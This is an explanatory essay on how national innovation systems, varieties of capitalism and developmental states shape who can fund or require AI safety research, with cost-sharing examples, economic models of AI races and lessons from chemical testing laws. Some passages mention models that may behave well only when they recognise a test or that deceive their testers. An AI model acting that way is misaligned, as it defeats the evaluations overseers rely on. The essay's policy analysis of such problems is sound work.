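# How a country's innovation system shapes who can require AI safety research

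## Innovation systems and three kinds of economy

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, or to measure how well they meet those aims. Countries differ in who can get it done. Suppose a company has built a new AI model, and some people worry that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Finding out takes expert testers and perhaps a few months of work. In one country, a ministry could order the company to run the tests, because it controls loans and licences that the company depends on. In another, engineers from rival companies would meet in a standards committee and agree on a test that all of them will run. In a third, the company's managers would decide for themselves whether to test, taking customers, investors and the courts into account.

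These are sketches of what political economists call the developmental state, the coordinated market economy and the liberal market economy, and no real country matches any of them exactly. The scholars who drew up these categories wanted to explain things like machine-tool exports and apprenticeships, and most of them wrote well before modern AI. Using their work to explain who pays for AI safety research, and who can require it, goes beyond what they did.

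### Who can do AI safety research

Some safety researchers study how a model reaches its answers. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training, and nobody writes down the reasoning that those numbers produce. Researchers therefore have to trace which internal patterns lead to which outputs, which requires access to the weights. Some companies publish their weights, so a university group can study those models on its own machines. When a company keeps its weights secret, only its staff and outsiders it gives access to can do this work.

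Testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, takes less access, since anyone with an account can question a model. But when a model refuses, the tester learns about its safeguards and very little about what it could do without them. Serious testing therefore usually needs a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. Tests that involve weapons also need weapons experts, many of whom work for governments. An AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and does or funds safety research, can bring these experts together with a version without safeguards if the developer agrees.

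Outsiders have the hardest time working on training methods that keep a model honest, so that it does not flatter its users or hide what it has done. Academics can try such a method on a small model, but finding out whether it works on the largest models requires training a large one that way. That takes the computers, code and data of a frontier developer, a company or laboratory that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

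A government that wants safety research can therefore buy some of it from universities. For the rest, it needs a lever to get a handful of firms to act. A lever is any power one actor can use to get another to do or pay for safety research, such as a statute or a condition on a grant.

### The innovation system

A country's innovation system is the set of firms, universities, funders, public agencies and rules that together produce and spread new technology there. The idea came from economists who were unhappy with how their colleagues explained growth. One of them, Lundvall, traces it in *Innovation System Research* to Friedrich List, a German who argued against Adam Smith in 1841 that a country trying to catch up with Britain needed an active government. The British economist Christopher Freeman used the phrase "national system of innovation" in an unpublished 1982 paper for a group of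 experts at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies. He introduced it to the literature in a 1987 book on Japan.

The founders of the idea of a national innovation system defined it somewhat differently. *National Systems of Innovation* (Lehmann and Schenkenhofer, 2020) quotes Freeman's definition, a network of public and private institutions that together "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies". In 1993, the American economist Richard Nelson wrote of institutions whose interactions "determine the innovative performance of national firms". Nelson's narrower definition dealt mainly with firms and research institutions, while Freeman and Lundvall also included learning inside firms and the spread of technology to its users. A researcher who applied the narrow definition to AI safety would count laboratories, grants and papers. The broad definition would also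 include what engineers learn from repairing failures in their own products, much of which is never published in a journal.

All of them rejected the linear model, the assumption that money spent on science turns into innovation. Part of their evidence came from Sappho, a Sussex University study that compared the organisations behind pairs of similar innovations, one of which had succeeded and the other failed. Firms whose divisions worked apart from one another, or that had little to do with their suppliers and customers, did worse. The lesson applies fairly well to AI safety. If a university finds a better way to detect deception in a model but no developer adopts it, the models that people use are no safer.

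*The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective* (Freeman, 1995) argues that countries still matter to innovation despite globalisation. Firms need a network of relationships to innovate, and national schools, industrial relations, technical institutions and government policy still shape that network. Countries seem to matter even more when the question is who can require AI safety research. AI models cross borders easily, but the statutes, grants and licences that can be used to require this research mostly come from national governments.

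### Liberal and coordinated market economies

An innovation system in this sense is a set of parts and links, a definition that does not sort countries into kinds. The political scientist Peter Hall and the economist David Soskice proposed a way of sorting them in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), which starts from the firm. They argue that what a firm can do depends on its relationships, and that every relationship is a coordination problem because the other side may cheat, leave or withhold information. They identify five spheres in which firms must solve such problems, and use Germany and the United States as their worked examples.

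| Sphere | The problem for the firm | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial relations | Settling wages and conditions | Unions and employer associations bargain for whole industries | Employers mostly deal with workers one by one |
| Training and education | Finding people with the right skills | Associations and unions supervise subsidised apprenticeships in industry-specific skills | Schools and universities teach general skills |
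| Corporate governance | Raising money | Investors know the firm through business networks and can wait for returns | Investors judge by published results and share price; venture capital backs new technology firms |
| Relations between firms | Getting supplies, customers and technology | Firms do joint research and set standards through associations | Firms rely on contracts, licences and hiring from one another; markets often settle standards |
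| The firm's own employees | Getting staff to cooperate and share what they know | Long tenure, and decisions by consensus | Short tenure, and top managers who decide alone |

Firms in a liberal market economy coordinate mainly through markets, contracts and internal hierarchy. Firms in a coordinated market economy use these too, but also coordinate through associations, long-term relations and negotiated standards. Hall and Soskice treat the two as opposite ends of a spectrum. They classed six of the larger OECD countries as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated, including Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Netherlands. They left six more, including France and Italy, in between.

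Apprenticeships are a clear example of coordination outside the market. A firm that spends years training a worker may lose that worker to a rival that trained nobody, and if every firm fears this, none will train. German employer associations press large firms to take apprentices, check that they do, and negotiate the skill categories. Wages for the same skill are roughly equal across an industry, which makes poaching difficult. Each firm can invest in training because it has good reason to expect that the others will too. In general, Hall and Soskice say, firms need institutions through which they can exchange information, monitor one another, punish those who defect, and talk long enough to reach a common view of the problem. Business associations, which represent the firms in a sector, can provide much of this.

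Relations between firms look like the sphere that matters most for AI safety research, since they include joint research, standards and the spread of technology. Until Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, American firms that worked closely together risked antitrust suits for triple damages. Hall and Soskice cite an estimate that, even when they wrote, only 1 to 7 per cent of American private research spending went to collaborative projects. German courts, by contrast, allow unusually open-ended contracts between firms if the contracts rest on the standards of the relevant industry association, which makes long joint projects easier to sustain.

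The institutions of each type also reinforce one another. Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary when the presence of one raises the returns from the other. A German firm whose investors can wait for returns can keep its skilled workers through a downturn. Workers who expect to stay will learn skills useful only in that firm or industry. Shared skills make common standards and joint research easier, and those dealings between firms produce the inside knowledge that lets investors wait. In America, by contrast, investors who watch current profits push firms to cut staff quickly when business is bad, so workers prefer general skills they can take anywhere, and technology then spreads largely because engineers change jobs.

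The two circles lead firms to respond differently to the same pressure. When a rising exchange rate made exports more expensive, British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers to protect their profits, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice also plotted countries by stock market size and strength of job protection, and found that the liberal and coordinated economies formed separate clusters.

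Because institutions complement one another, an institution copied from a country where it works well may do little in a country that lacks the institutions that support it. Hall and Soskice thought that a British government would raise skills more by expanding formal education than by imitating German apprenticeships. The same reasoning led them to distinguish market-incentive policies, which change prices or competition and leave firms to respond, from coordination-oriented policies, which need firms to share information and act together.

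### Radical and incremental innovation

Hall and Soskice therefore predict that a country's institutions give its firms an edge in some activities over others, which they call comparative institutional advantage. Liberal economies should do better at radical innovation, which means entirely new products or major changes in how firms make things. A firm there can hire a whole team for a risky project and let it go if the project fails, buy another company for its technology, or raise venture capital. Coordinated economies should do better at incremental innovation, a steady run of small improvements to what already exists, because workers who feel secure in their jobs will suggest changes that might alter those jobs, and suppliers who expect to stay will suggest improvements too.

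Their evidence came from European Patent Office data for 1983–84 and 1993–94. For each of thirty classes of technology, they took the class's share of a country's own patents and subtracted its share of patents worldwide, so a positive figure means the country specialises in that class. Germany specialised in mechanical engineering, transport, machine tools and consumer durables, where progress is typically incremental. The United States specialised in biotechnology, medical engineering, semiconductors and telecommunications, where progress is typically radical. The two countries' patterns of specialisation were nearly opposite in both periods.

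This is suggestive, but it compares only two countries. It also labels whole fields as radical or incremental, so a minor biotechnology patent counts towards radical innovation while a major machine-tool patent does not. Part of the mirror effect may also come from the index, which measures each country against a world total. America and Germany both make up a large share of that total, so where one is far above the average, the other is more likely to fall below it. Later scholars who tested the claim on more countries got mixed results.

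Hall and Soskice name software development among the fields that call for radical innovation. On their logic, the companies that train the most capable AI models should cluster in liberal economies. It is much less clear what they would have predicted for safety research, because some of it, such as working out how a model reaches its answers, looks like founding a new field, while other work, such as making a product slightly more reliable with every release, looks more like what German machine-tool makers do.

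### The developmental state

The idea of the developmental state, which steers industrial growth by directing credit, subsidies and licences to chosen firms and asking for performance in return, comes from a separate body of work. Chalmers Johnson, an American political scientist, started this research with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Haggard (2015), in *The developmental state is dead*, sums up a core claim of this research, that Japan's fast growth after the war owed much to industrial policies that differed from both state socialist planning and the "regulatory state". Alice Amsden then wrote the standard account of South Korea, where subsidies came with conditions, and Robert Wade wrote the standard account of Taiwan.

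A state with this much power over firms could just as easily steal from them, or let them steal from it. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans argued that some states did neither because they had both autonomy and embeddedness. *The Always Embedded State* (2018) describes autonomy as having a professional civil service that can form a coherent industrial policy and keep from preying on the economy. It describes embeddedness as dense ties between ministries and leading industrialists, through which the two sides negotiate goals. Not every interventionist state had both. The publisher of Evans's book, Princeton University Press, lists Zaire as his example of a predatory state and Korea as a developmental one, with Brazil and India in between.

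The developmental state has no place on the line between liberal and coordinated economies because it describes what a state does, while Hall and Soskice begin with how firms deal with one another. They explicitly set their approach against Johnson's. He and others saw the task of policy as getting firms to cooperate with the government, whereas Hall and Soskice saw it as getting firms to cooperate with each other. *Global Varieties of Capitalism* (Feldmann 2019) reports that critics have long complained that they neglect the state. It reviews one remedy, by Andrew Walter and Xiaoke Zhang, which rates East Asian economies on how far the state organises the economy and, separately, on how far firms and other social actors coordinate. A country can then be high on both scales, which is how they place Taiwan. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly where "high" begins, and scholars still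 disagree about Japan, which Hall and Soskice count as a coordinated market economy. Feldmann also warns that states in these regions now play a very different part than they did in the heyday of the developmental state.

The different starting points reflect a disagreement about whether a government can learn enough to direct firms. Hall and Soskice doubt it, because a government seldom knows enough about firms' business, and firms will not confide in a powerful state that may later use what it learns against them. They consider a strong state a handicap here, and cite Britain's failed schemes for reorganising its industries. Evans thought a strong state could learn what it needed if its officials were honest and close to industry. In AI, a few frontier developers hold much of the knowledge a ministry would need before it could order a useful safety experiment.

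## Why firms underfund some safety research

Governments would have little need for ways to influence frontier developers if those companies did all the safety research worth doing. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for some of it. Customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem wins business. For other safety research, the company would pay the whole cost but get only a small part of the benefit. Economists explained this problem for research in general more than sixty years ago.

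### Research as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who have not paid. Street lighting is the usual example, and knowledge is nearly a public good too. Once somebody has shown that a way of training a model makes it less likely to lie, using the result costs each laboratory about the same whether one laboratory uses it or a hundred do.

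*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why firms in a free market will invest too little in research. Research is risky, and firms cannot fully insure against failure, because an insured firm would try less hard to succeed. A firm can capture only part of the value of its findings. A finding costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price that rewards the researcher also keeps some users away.

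For AI safety, the most important reason is that firms struggle to capture the value of their research. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Products tend to reveal the knowledge that went into them, and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents help only partly. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might charge firms that use the metal, but an inventor who then tests related metals has also used the discovery, and no workable patent law could make everyone along that chain pay. Underfunding should therefore be worst for basic research, which feeds into other research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not run for profit, would have to fund research.

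Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. According to the abstract of his later essay on that paper, nobody can predict which inventions basic research will make possible, so the results should be public. In the essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he still held that patents on basic findings slow progress, but he had come to think the market-failure argument incomplete. Showing that markets do a job badly does not explain why universities do it well, and he thought economists should study all the institutions involved from the start. For AI safety, Arrow's argument gives a reason for someone other than the developer to pay, but it does not settle who should, and the candidates differ by country.

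### Who gains from a safety finding

Developers can keep much more of the benefit from some kinds of safety research than from others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. They cause frequent, small accidents and discourage banks and other cautious customers from relying on the models. A company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition should push developers to spend a lot on it.

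Some safety research helps every developer about equally, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, methods for tracing how a model reaches its answers, and ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. These fields are young and need exploratory research, which costs a lot before it yields results that rivals can then copy. More competitors can make the underfunding worse, because each company then has fewer sales over which to spread the same fixed cost.

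In a third group of cases, most of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people it protects are not customers. Courts could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over than one that would bankrupt it once. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that developers neglect these risks. He cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer of the experts chose "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, which Trout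 takes to mean that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is thin evidence, since the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

Many projects belong in more than one of these groups. A method for detecting when a model lies might improve the developer's product, help its rivals and protect the public.

### Six developers and one method

Suppose a safety method costs 30 million dollars to develop and is worth 8 million to each of six developers, all of which can use it once it exists. The total value is 48 million, so the group would gain 18 million by developing it, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose 22 million.

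Sharing the cost helps only if enough developers join. If three joined, each would pay 10 million and lose 2 million. If four joined, each would pay 7.5 million and gain 0.5 million, while the other two would get the method for nothing and gain 8 million each.

If all six join, each pays 5 million and gains 3 million, but the group is unstable. A member that leaves raises its gain from 3 million to 8 million, because the other five will still find the project worthwhile at 6 million each. A group of five has the same problem. A group of four can hold together, since the project would collapse if anyone left. But every developer would rather be one of the two outside, so each has a reason to wait for the others to sign first, and if they all wait, nobody develops the method.

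Leaving aside compulsory insurance and minimum spending rules, the main ways governments and firms can change these sums are a public grant, a levy, a binding consortium and a legal duty. How well each works depends on who benefits. The table compares the method above with one that guards against a rare disaster. The second method also costs 30 million and is worth 48 million in total, but each developer gains only 1 million and the public gains the other 42 million.

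| Remedy | Method worth 8 million to each developer | Method worth 1 million to each developer and 42 million to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Public grant of 30 million | Taxpayers pay, and each developer gains 8 million | Taxpayers pay 30 million, and the public gains 42 million |
| Levy of 5 million on each developer | Each developer gains 3 million | Each developer loses 4 million, and the public gains 42 million |
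| Binding consortium of all six | Each developer gains 3 million | No consortium forms, because the six would gain only 6 million between them |
| Legal duty to have the method, with the cost shared equally | Each developer gains 3 million | Each developer loses 4 million, and the public gains 42 million |

A grant removes the need for developers to agree, but officials have to pick a method worth funding. If the work needs a developer's secret weights, the researchers will still need that developer's permission. A levy makes every developer pay the same amount, so a small developer to which the method was worth only 3 million would pay 5 million and lose 2 million.

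A consortium could agree that nobody pays unless all six developers sign. A developer that refused would then end the project and lose its own gain of 3 million. But the other five could still gain 2 million each by going ahead without it, and a developer that knew this might still refuse. The members need some way to hold one another to the agreement, as German employer associations do with apprenticeships, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree.

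The effect of a legal duty depends heavily on its wording. If the law makes each developer invent its own method, the six will spend 180 million in total on something worth 48 million. If they may share one method, a fine for not having it makes the method worth more to each of them. If the fine is above 22 million, a developer would rather pay the full 30 million alone than go without, though each would still prefer someone else to pay.

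In theory, mergers would also get the method funded, since a company made up of four of the six developers would value it at 32 million and pay for it alone. But Arrow calculated that a monopolist gains less from a cost-cutting invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry does, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already earns.

### What models of the AI industry predict

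In practice, few developers know what a method will be worth, and developers can also compete by being safer or faster than their rivals. Several economic models published in 2025 and 2026 try to account for these factors.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear the cost of accidents. For example, a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages its agency's reputation. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, and this training helps every agency. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the supplier, chooses how much extra training to do for itself, and competes for customers.

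The agencies generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch agencies. The supplier may do too little, because it profits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Suppose the agencies pay a flat fee, the supplier gets half of each gain, and the usefulness of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas imply that, while the agencies are still adding training of their own, the supplier collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies as a group would be willing to pay for more, but none does because each bargains separately.

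In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard for the supplier's AI model never lowers total safety investment and can raise it, but a very strict standard might drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies avoid that risk but cost public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and similar firms, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. His results therefore apply to harms like bad advice and offensive answers, and cannot show whether developers spend enough on preventing disasters.

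*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of them go to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources for each firm lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many, so a government that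 subsidises developers without conditions could raise or lower the risk.

More competitors may not always increase the danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the same three economists, presents a different model in which the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The two models describe the race differently, and nobody yet has the data to say which is closer to the AI industry.

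Firms' exposure to a shared disaster may not restrain them much either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every competitor alike, so its size doesn't affect whether a firm prefers to move first or second. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each laboratory takes into account only part of the danger it adds. With three laboratories, each considers a third of that danger but the full advantage of arriving earlier. In one scenario, racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when laboratories spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research. Making all of them spend 25 per cent lowers the chance to 54 per cent. A common limit on the share that goes to research on stronger models, chosen to suit the laboratories' joint interest, lowers it to 4 per cent. The 75 per cent figure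 is a judgement borrowed from a published scenario, so the exact numbers are less informative than the model's finding that slowing down reduces the risk much more than spending more on safety research.

Safety research is expensive for firms partly because chips that run safety experiments cannot serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. A grant to a university does little to reduce this expense. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan argues that which of those two uses should give way depends mainly on how much computing power customers would get once the most intense period of AI development ended. If they would get more than about 64 per cent of it, delay would hurt them a lot, and they should give up some service now. If they would get less, it is better to take at least some of the computing power from research on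 stronger models. Gan applies this test to one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and finds that research on stronger models is the better source.

In this paper a regulator makes the choice, so the paper cannot show that a company would make the same one. In 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to research on keeping superhuman AI under control. It later disbanded the team that worked on this problem, as Trout notes.

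Firms can also free-ride on what their rivals learn after release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technology that can release a product now or test it privately and release it later. If private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other's release to show whether the technology is safe. If the first to release wins many more customers, both may release too early. Better tests do not always reduce the danger of a race. The paper suggests that making firms liable for more of the harm would help align their joint interest with the public's. Firms might still race one another, however, and the paper suggests there is also a case for direct regulation.

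### When outside money replaces a firm's own

There is a good argument against paying for safety research with public or charitable money. Developers already do a lot of it, because accidents cost them sales and invite regulation, and they can spend less if somebody else pays. Suppose four of the six developers were about to pay 7.5 million each when the government announced a grant of 30 million. They would withdraw, and the public would have spent 30 million on a method the developers would have funded anyway. Outside money may also prevent the small accidents that would have persuaded companies and legislators to do more.

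Studies of research in general suggest that public money more often adds to private spending than replaces it. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours such funding, quotes a finding that each public dollar given to firms leads to an average of $1.70 of research. It says public money for university and government laboratories usually brings in a further 10 to 30 cents per dollar. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing, argues that open, exploratory research guides and complements companies' own research. The ITIF figures are averages over many fields, and neither source measures the effect on AI safety research, where a few rich companies might have done much of the work anyway.

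The argument is strongest for work that a developer would soon have done for its own customers, such as reducing false answers, refining familiar training methods or fixing security holes. How far it extends depends partly on how the company earns its money. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some commercial strategies lead customers to demand more safety and security than others do. A company that sells to hospitals will probably get more demands for reliability from its customers than one that sells advertising.

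Firms have much less incentive to fund exploratory safety research that rivals could copy, or safety work that customers will never notice because it addresses rare disasters. Developers have some reason to fear a disaster. Trout recalls that the backlash after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry. But it hurt careful and careless operators alike. An industry's good reputation is itself a public good, so each AI developer can hope that its rivals will pay to protect it.

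## What it means to require safety research

A government that wants more safety research than developers will fund on their own can pay for it or use its power over the developers. Politicians who promise to make companies do safety research may mean several different things, most of which would not require a company to find out anything new.

### Paying, testing, planning and finding out

A research requirement is an enforceable duty to produce new safety knowledge. Suppose officials worry that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. They could pay a university to study the problem, which puts no duty on the developer. They could order the developer to run a fixed set of existing tests and hand over the scores, or to publish a plan for dealing with the risk. Of the options open to them, only an order to develop a way of telling whether a model behaves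 differently under test, and to show that the method works, would be a research requirement.

In this example, officials doubt the existing tests, so the developer could pass all of them and nobody would know more than before. A plan might include the right experiments, but nobody has to run them unless the law also requires the developer to carry out the plan.

The usual kinds of regulation are better suited to requiring tests and plans than research. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes four kinds. Prescriptive rules spell out what a firm must do. Licensing makes a firm get permission before it sells. Management-based regulation makes a firm assess its own risks and write a plan for them. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. This last kind can force research without mentioning it. If the law bars any model that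 gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and no known safeguard is good enough, the developer must invent one or keep the model off the market. But officials can enforce such a rule only if they can measure the result, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that for a model that may be fooling its testers.

To hold a developer to a research requirement, a government needs legal authority over it, some idea of what the research could find, staff who can judge the results, and a sanction that is worse for the developer than complying. Authority to demand documents is not enough, because a company that never ran an experiment can truthfully say it has no documents about it. Officials who do not know what a developer could learn from its models may order research that is impossible, or that the developer's engineers have already done but never published.

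A regulator's staff matter more here than in most regulation because honest research often fails. A developer that reports after a year that it found nothing may have tried hard, or it may have chosen an experiment that could not have produced a damaging result. No law can sensibly punish a company for failing to make a discovery. In practice, an order to do research would have to specify a question, a deadline and a minimum number of people and amount of computing power, and someone competent would have to approve the design before the work began.

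Few governments can hire many people able to judge AI safety research. Clark and Hadfield point out that Alphabet spent 16.5 billion dollars on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about 6 billion. They suggest that governments license private regulators and require each developer to hire one. Private regulators could pay higher salaries, but they would also depend on fees from the companies they judge. Clark and Hadfield themselves discuss the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about leaving oversight to private bodies.

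### The levers

A government can apply pressure through several levers, and private bodies hold some of the others. The table lists possible ways each lever could lead to research and possible ways to evade it, both inferred from how the lever works.

| Lever | Who holds it | How it could reach safety research | How a firm could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, which usually passes the power to an agency | The agency orders developers to study a named question and report | It writes up work it had already done, or runs a study too weak to find a problem |
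| Licence or market access | The agency that approves sales | A developer cannot sell until it hands over its findings | It files a thick dossier and counts on nobody checking it |
| Grant and subsidy conditions | Research funders, ministries and public banks | A developer gets money or cheap computing power in return for results | It gives a project it had already planned a new title |
| Procurement | Public bodies that buy AI, such as defence ministries and health services | The contract demands evidence on how the system fails | It studies the government's version and leaves the public one alone |
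| Technical standards | Standards bodies and business associations | Engineers agree that current tests fall short and divide up the work of designing better ones | It presses for a standard that it already meets |
| Liability and insurance | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Whoever pays for accidents has a reason to study how to prevent them | It spends the money on lawyers, or insures itself through a subsidiary |
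| Control of chips or exports | Governments of the countries that design or make advanced chips | A developer gets chips or an export licence only if it does the research | It books ordinary training as safety work, or trains its models in another country |
| Voluntary pledges | The developer, under pressure from staff, customers and the press | It promises money or computing power in public | It lets the promise lapse |

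The holders of these levers can also combine them. Clark and Hadfield describe a California rule that requires garages repairing car air conditioning to use equipment that meets a standard written by a private engineers' society. A contract can likewise make a voluntary pledge binding. After a fire at a Bangladeshi clothing factory in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in 2013, American retailers wrote safety standards into their supply contracts and set up a body to inspect factories. European retailers went further and signed an accord that committed them to help fund factory safety programmes and let outside arbitrators enforce that commitment. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was not backed by a contract of this kind, but AI developers could sign one to fund research together.

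### Why firms keep secrets from powerful governments

Most of these levers work better when officials know what a developer could do, but the developer decides how much to tell them. The political scientist Stewart Wood, on whose work Hall and Soskice draw, sorted policies partly by how much of this knowledge they require. A ministry can use market-incentive policies, such as tax breaks or funding for basic research, without knowing any firm's plans. Coordination-oriented policies try to improve particular skills or technologies and depend on firms acting together, so whoever runs them has to know a good deal about what each firm is doing.

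Firms hesitate to share information with a government that may later use it against them, because the government's priorities can shift for reasons firms cannot predict. If an AI developer shows officials an experiment in which its model deceived its testers, it helps them understand the problem but also gives them grounds to block the model. A developer that expects this has a reason to run fewer such experiments. To require research, a government needs as much information from firms as it would for a coordination-oriented policy, but its power to enforce the requirement gives firms a motive to withhold that information.

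Governments of coordinated market economies have often got round this by working through business associations. An association answers to its member firms, so they will trust it with facts they would keep from a ministry. The association gains money and authority in return for running the policy.

Even then, firms must believe that the government will keep its side of the deal. Wood argued that they believe this more readily when they can punish a government that breaks the deal, for example through influence inside the governing parties or several chances to block a law. British producers had little such leverage because Britain's system concentrates power in the cabinet. In Wood's account, this kept them wary of successive schemes to reorganise industry. French governments had trouble with technology schemes that needed firms to cooperate, partly because they could not find associations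 broad enough to run them.

These cases concern training and industrial reorganisation, where the government wanted firms to become more productive. Safety differs because a regulator can punish concealment as well as bad results. Officials could also promise not to act against a developer based on what it reports voluntarily, but that promise would be hard to keep if the report described an immediate danger.

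### What chemical laws produced

Governments have long tried to get chemical companies to produce knowledge about their own products. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests on chemicals already on sale, but only after the agency showed that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in substantial amounts. The EPA therefore needed some evidence of a chemical's danger or exposure before it could require companies to produce better data.

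*Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had required tests on about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on sale when it began its reviews in 1979. Agency officials said a single testing rule could take two to ten years to complete. Companies that wanted to sell a new chemical had to submit any data they already had but did not have to produce more, and only about 15 per cent of their notices contained health and safety data. Companies therefore had a reason not to test, since they might have to report any harm they found.

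The agency turned to volunteers, and companies offered basic data on most of about 2,800 chemicals sold in large volumes, but none would take on about 300 of them. In a pilot programme on children's exposure, the agency decided that five chemicals needed further study. The sponsor of one agreed to do it, the sponsor of two others declined because it had stopped making them, and the sponsor of the remaining two had not decided.

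Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA has been able to issue a test order without writing a full rule when it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risks. It must still explain the need, show how it used existing data and justify any tests on vertebrate animals. By April 2026, EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* had only 15 chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a second audit with the same main title, reports that the agency required tests on 34 chemicals between 2009 and 2013 under the old procedure. The comparison is rough because the list leaves out any tests that EPA obtained by rule or agreement. Still, the reform clearly did not lead to a surge in test orders, and EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes drafting one as "complex and resource-intensive".

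The new orders can also fail in court. In March 2022 the agency ordered seven companies to feed quail an industrial chemical, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, to test whether long exposure harms birds' reproduction. The companies formed a consortium under a trade association, the Vinyl Institute, which sued. A federal appeals court set the order aside in July 2024. The court held in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024) that the agency could not defend the order with material it had kept from the public until the lawsuit began. An AI regulator could face the same problem if its best reason for ordering an experiment comes from confidential tests of a developer's model.

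The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical each year to register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Registration is a condition of sale, so a company that delays loses business. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* counts nearly 90,000 registrations by the end of the phase-in for existing chemicals in 2018. That number is not directly comparable with the American 200, because several companies may register the same chemical and a registration may rely on old studies or computer models, but the gap is too large for these differences alone to explain.

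According to the *Report REACH Evaluation*, the European Chemicals Agency checked more than 2,000 of the dossiers, covering 700 substances, and found that 70 per cent did not meet the legal requirements. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks in 2025 still led to 208 requests for more data, and that the agency judged 70 per cent of the replies it received that year sufficient. If the agency picks dossiers that already look weak, these figures make the whole collection seem worse than it is. Either way, companies learned that they could enter the market with an incomplete dossier and fill the gaps if asked.

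Britain kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU. Most British dossiers contain little data because of transitional arrangements, and HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records that the regulator finished only 13 compliance checks that year. A similar rule produces much less information when companies can postpone submitting data and few officials are checking.

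Neither law strictly requires research. The quail study would have produced a new fact about one chemical, but by a standard method, and both laws depend on many such methods that toxicologists had already agreed on. AI has some equivalents, such as question sets that measure how much a model knows about dangerous viruses, but it has no agreed method for finding out whether a model is hiding something. An AI law modeled on REACH would reliably collect results from existing tests but would do much less to produce better ones.

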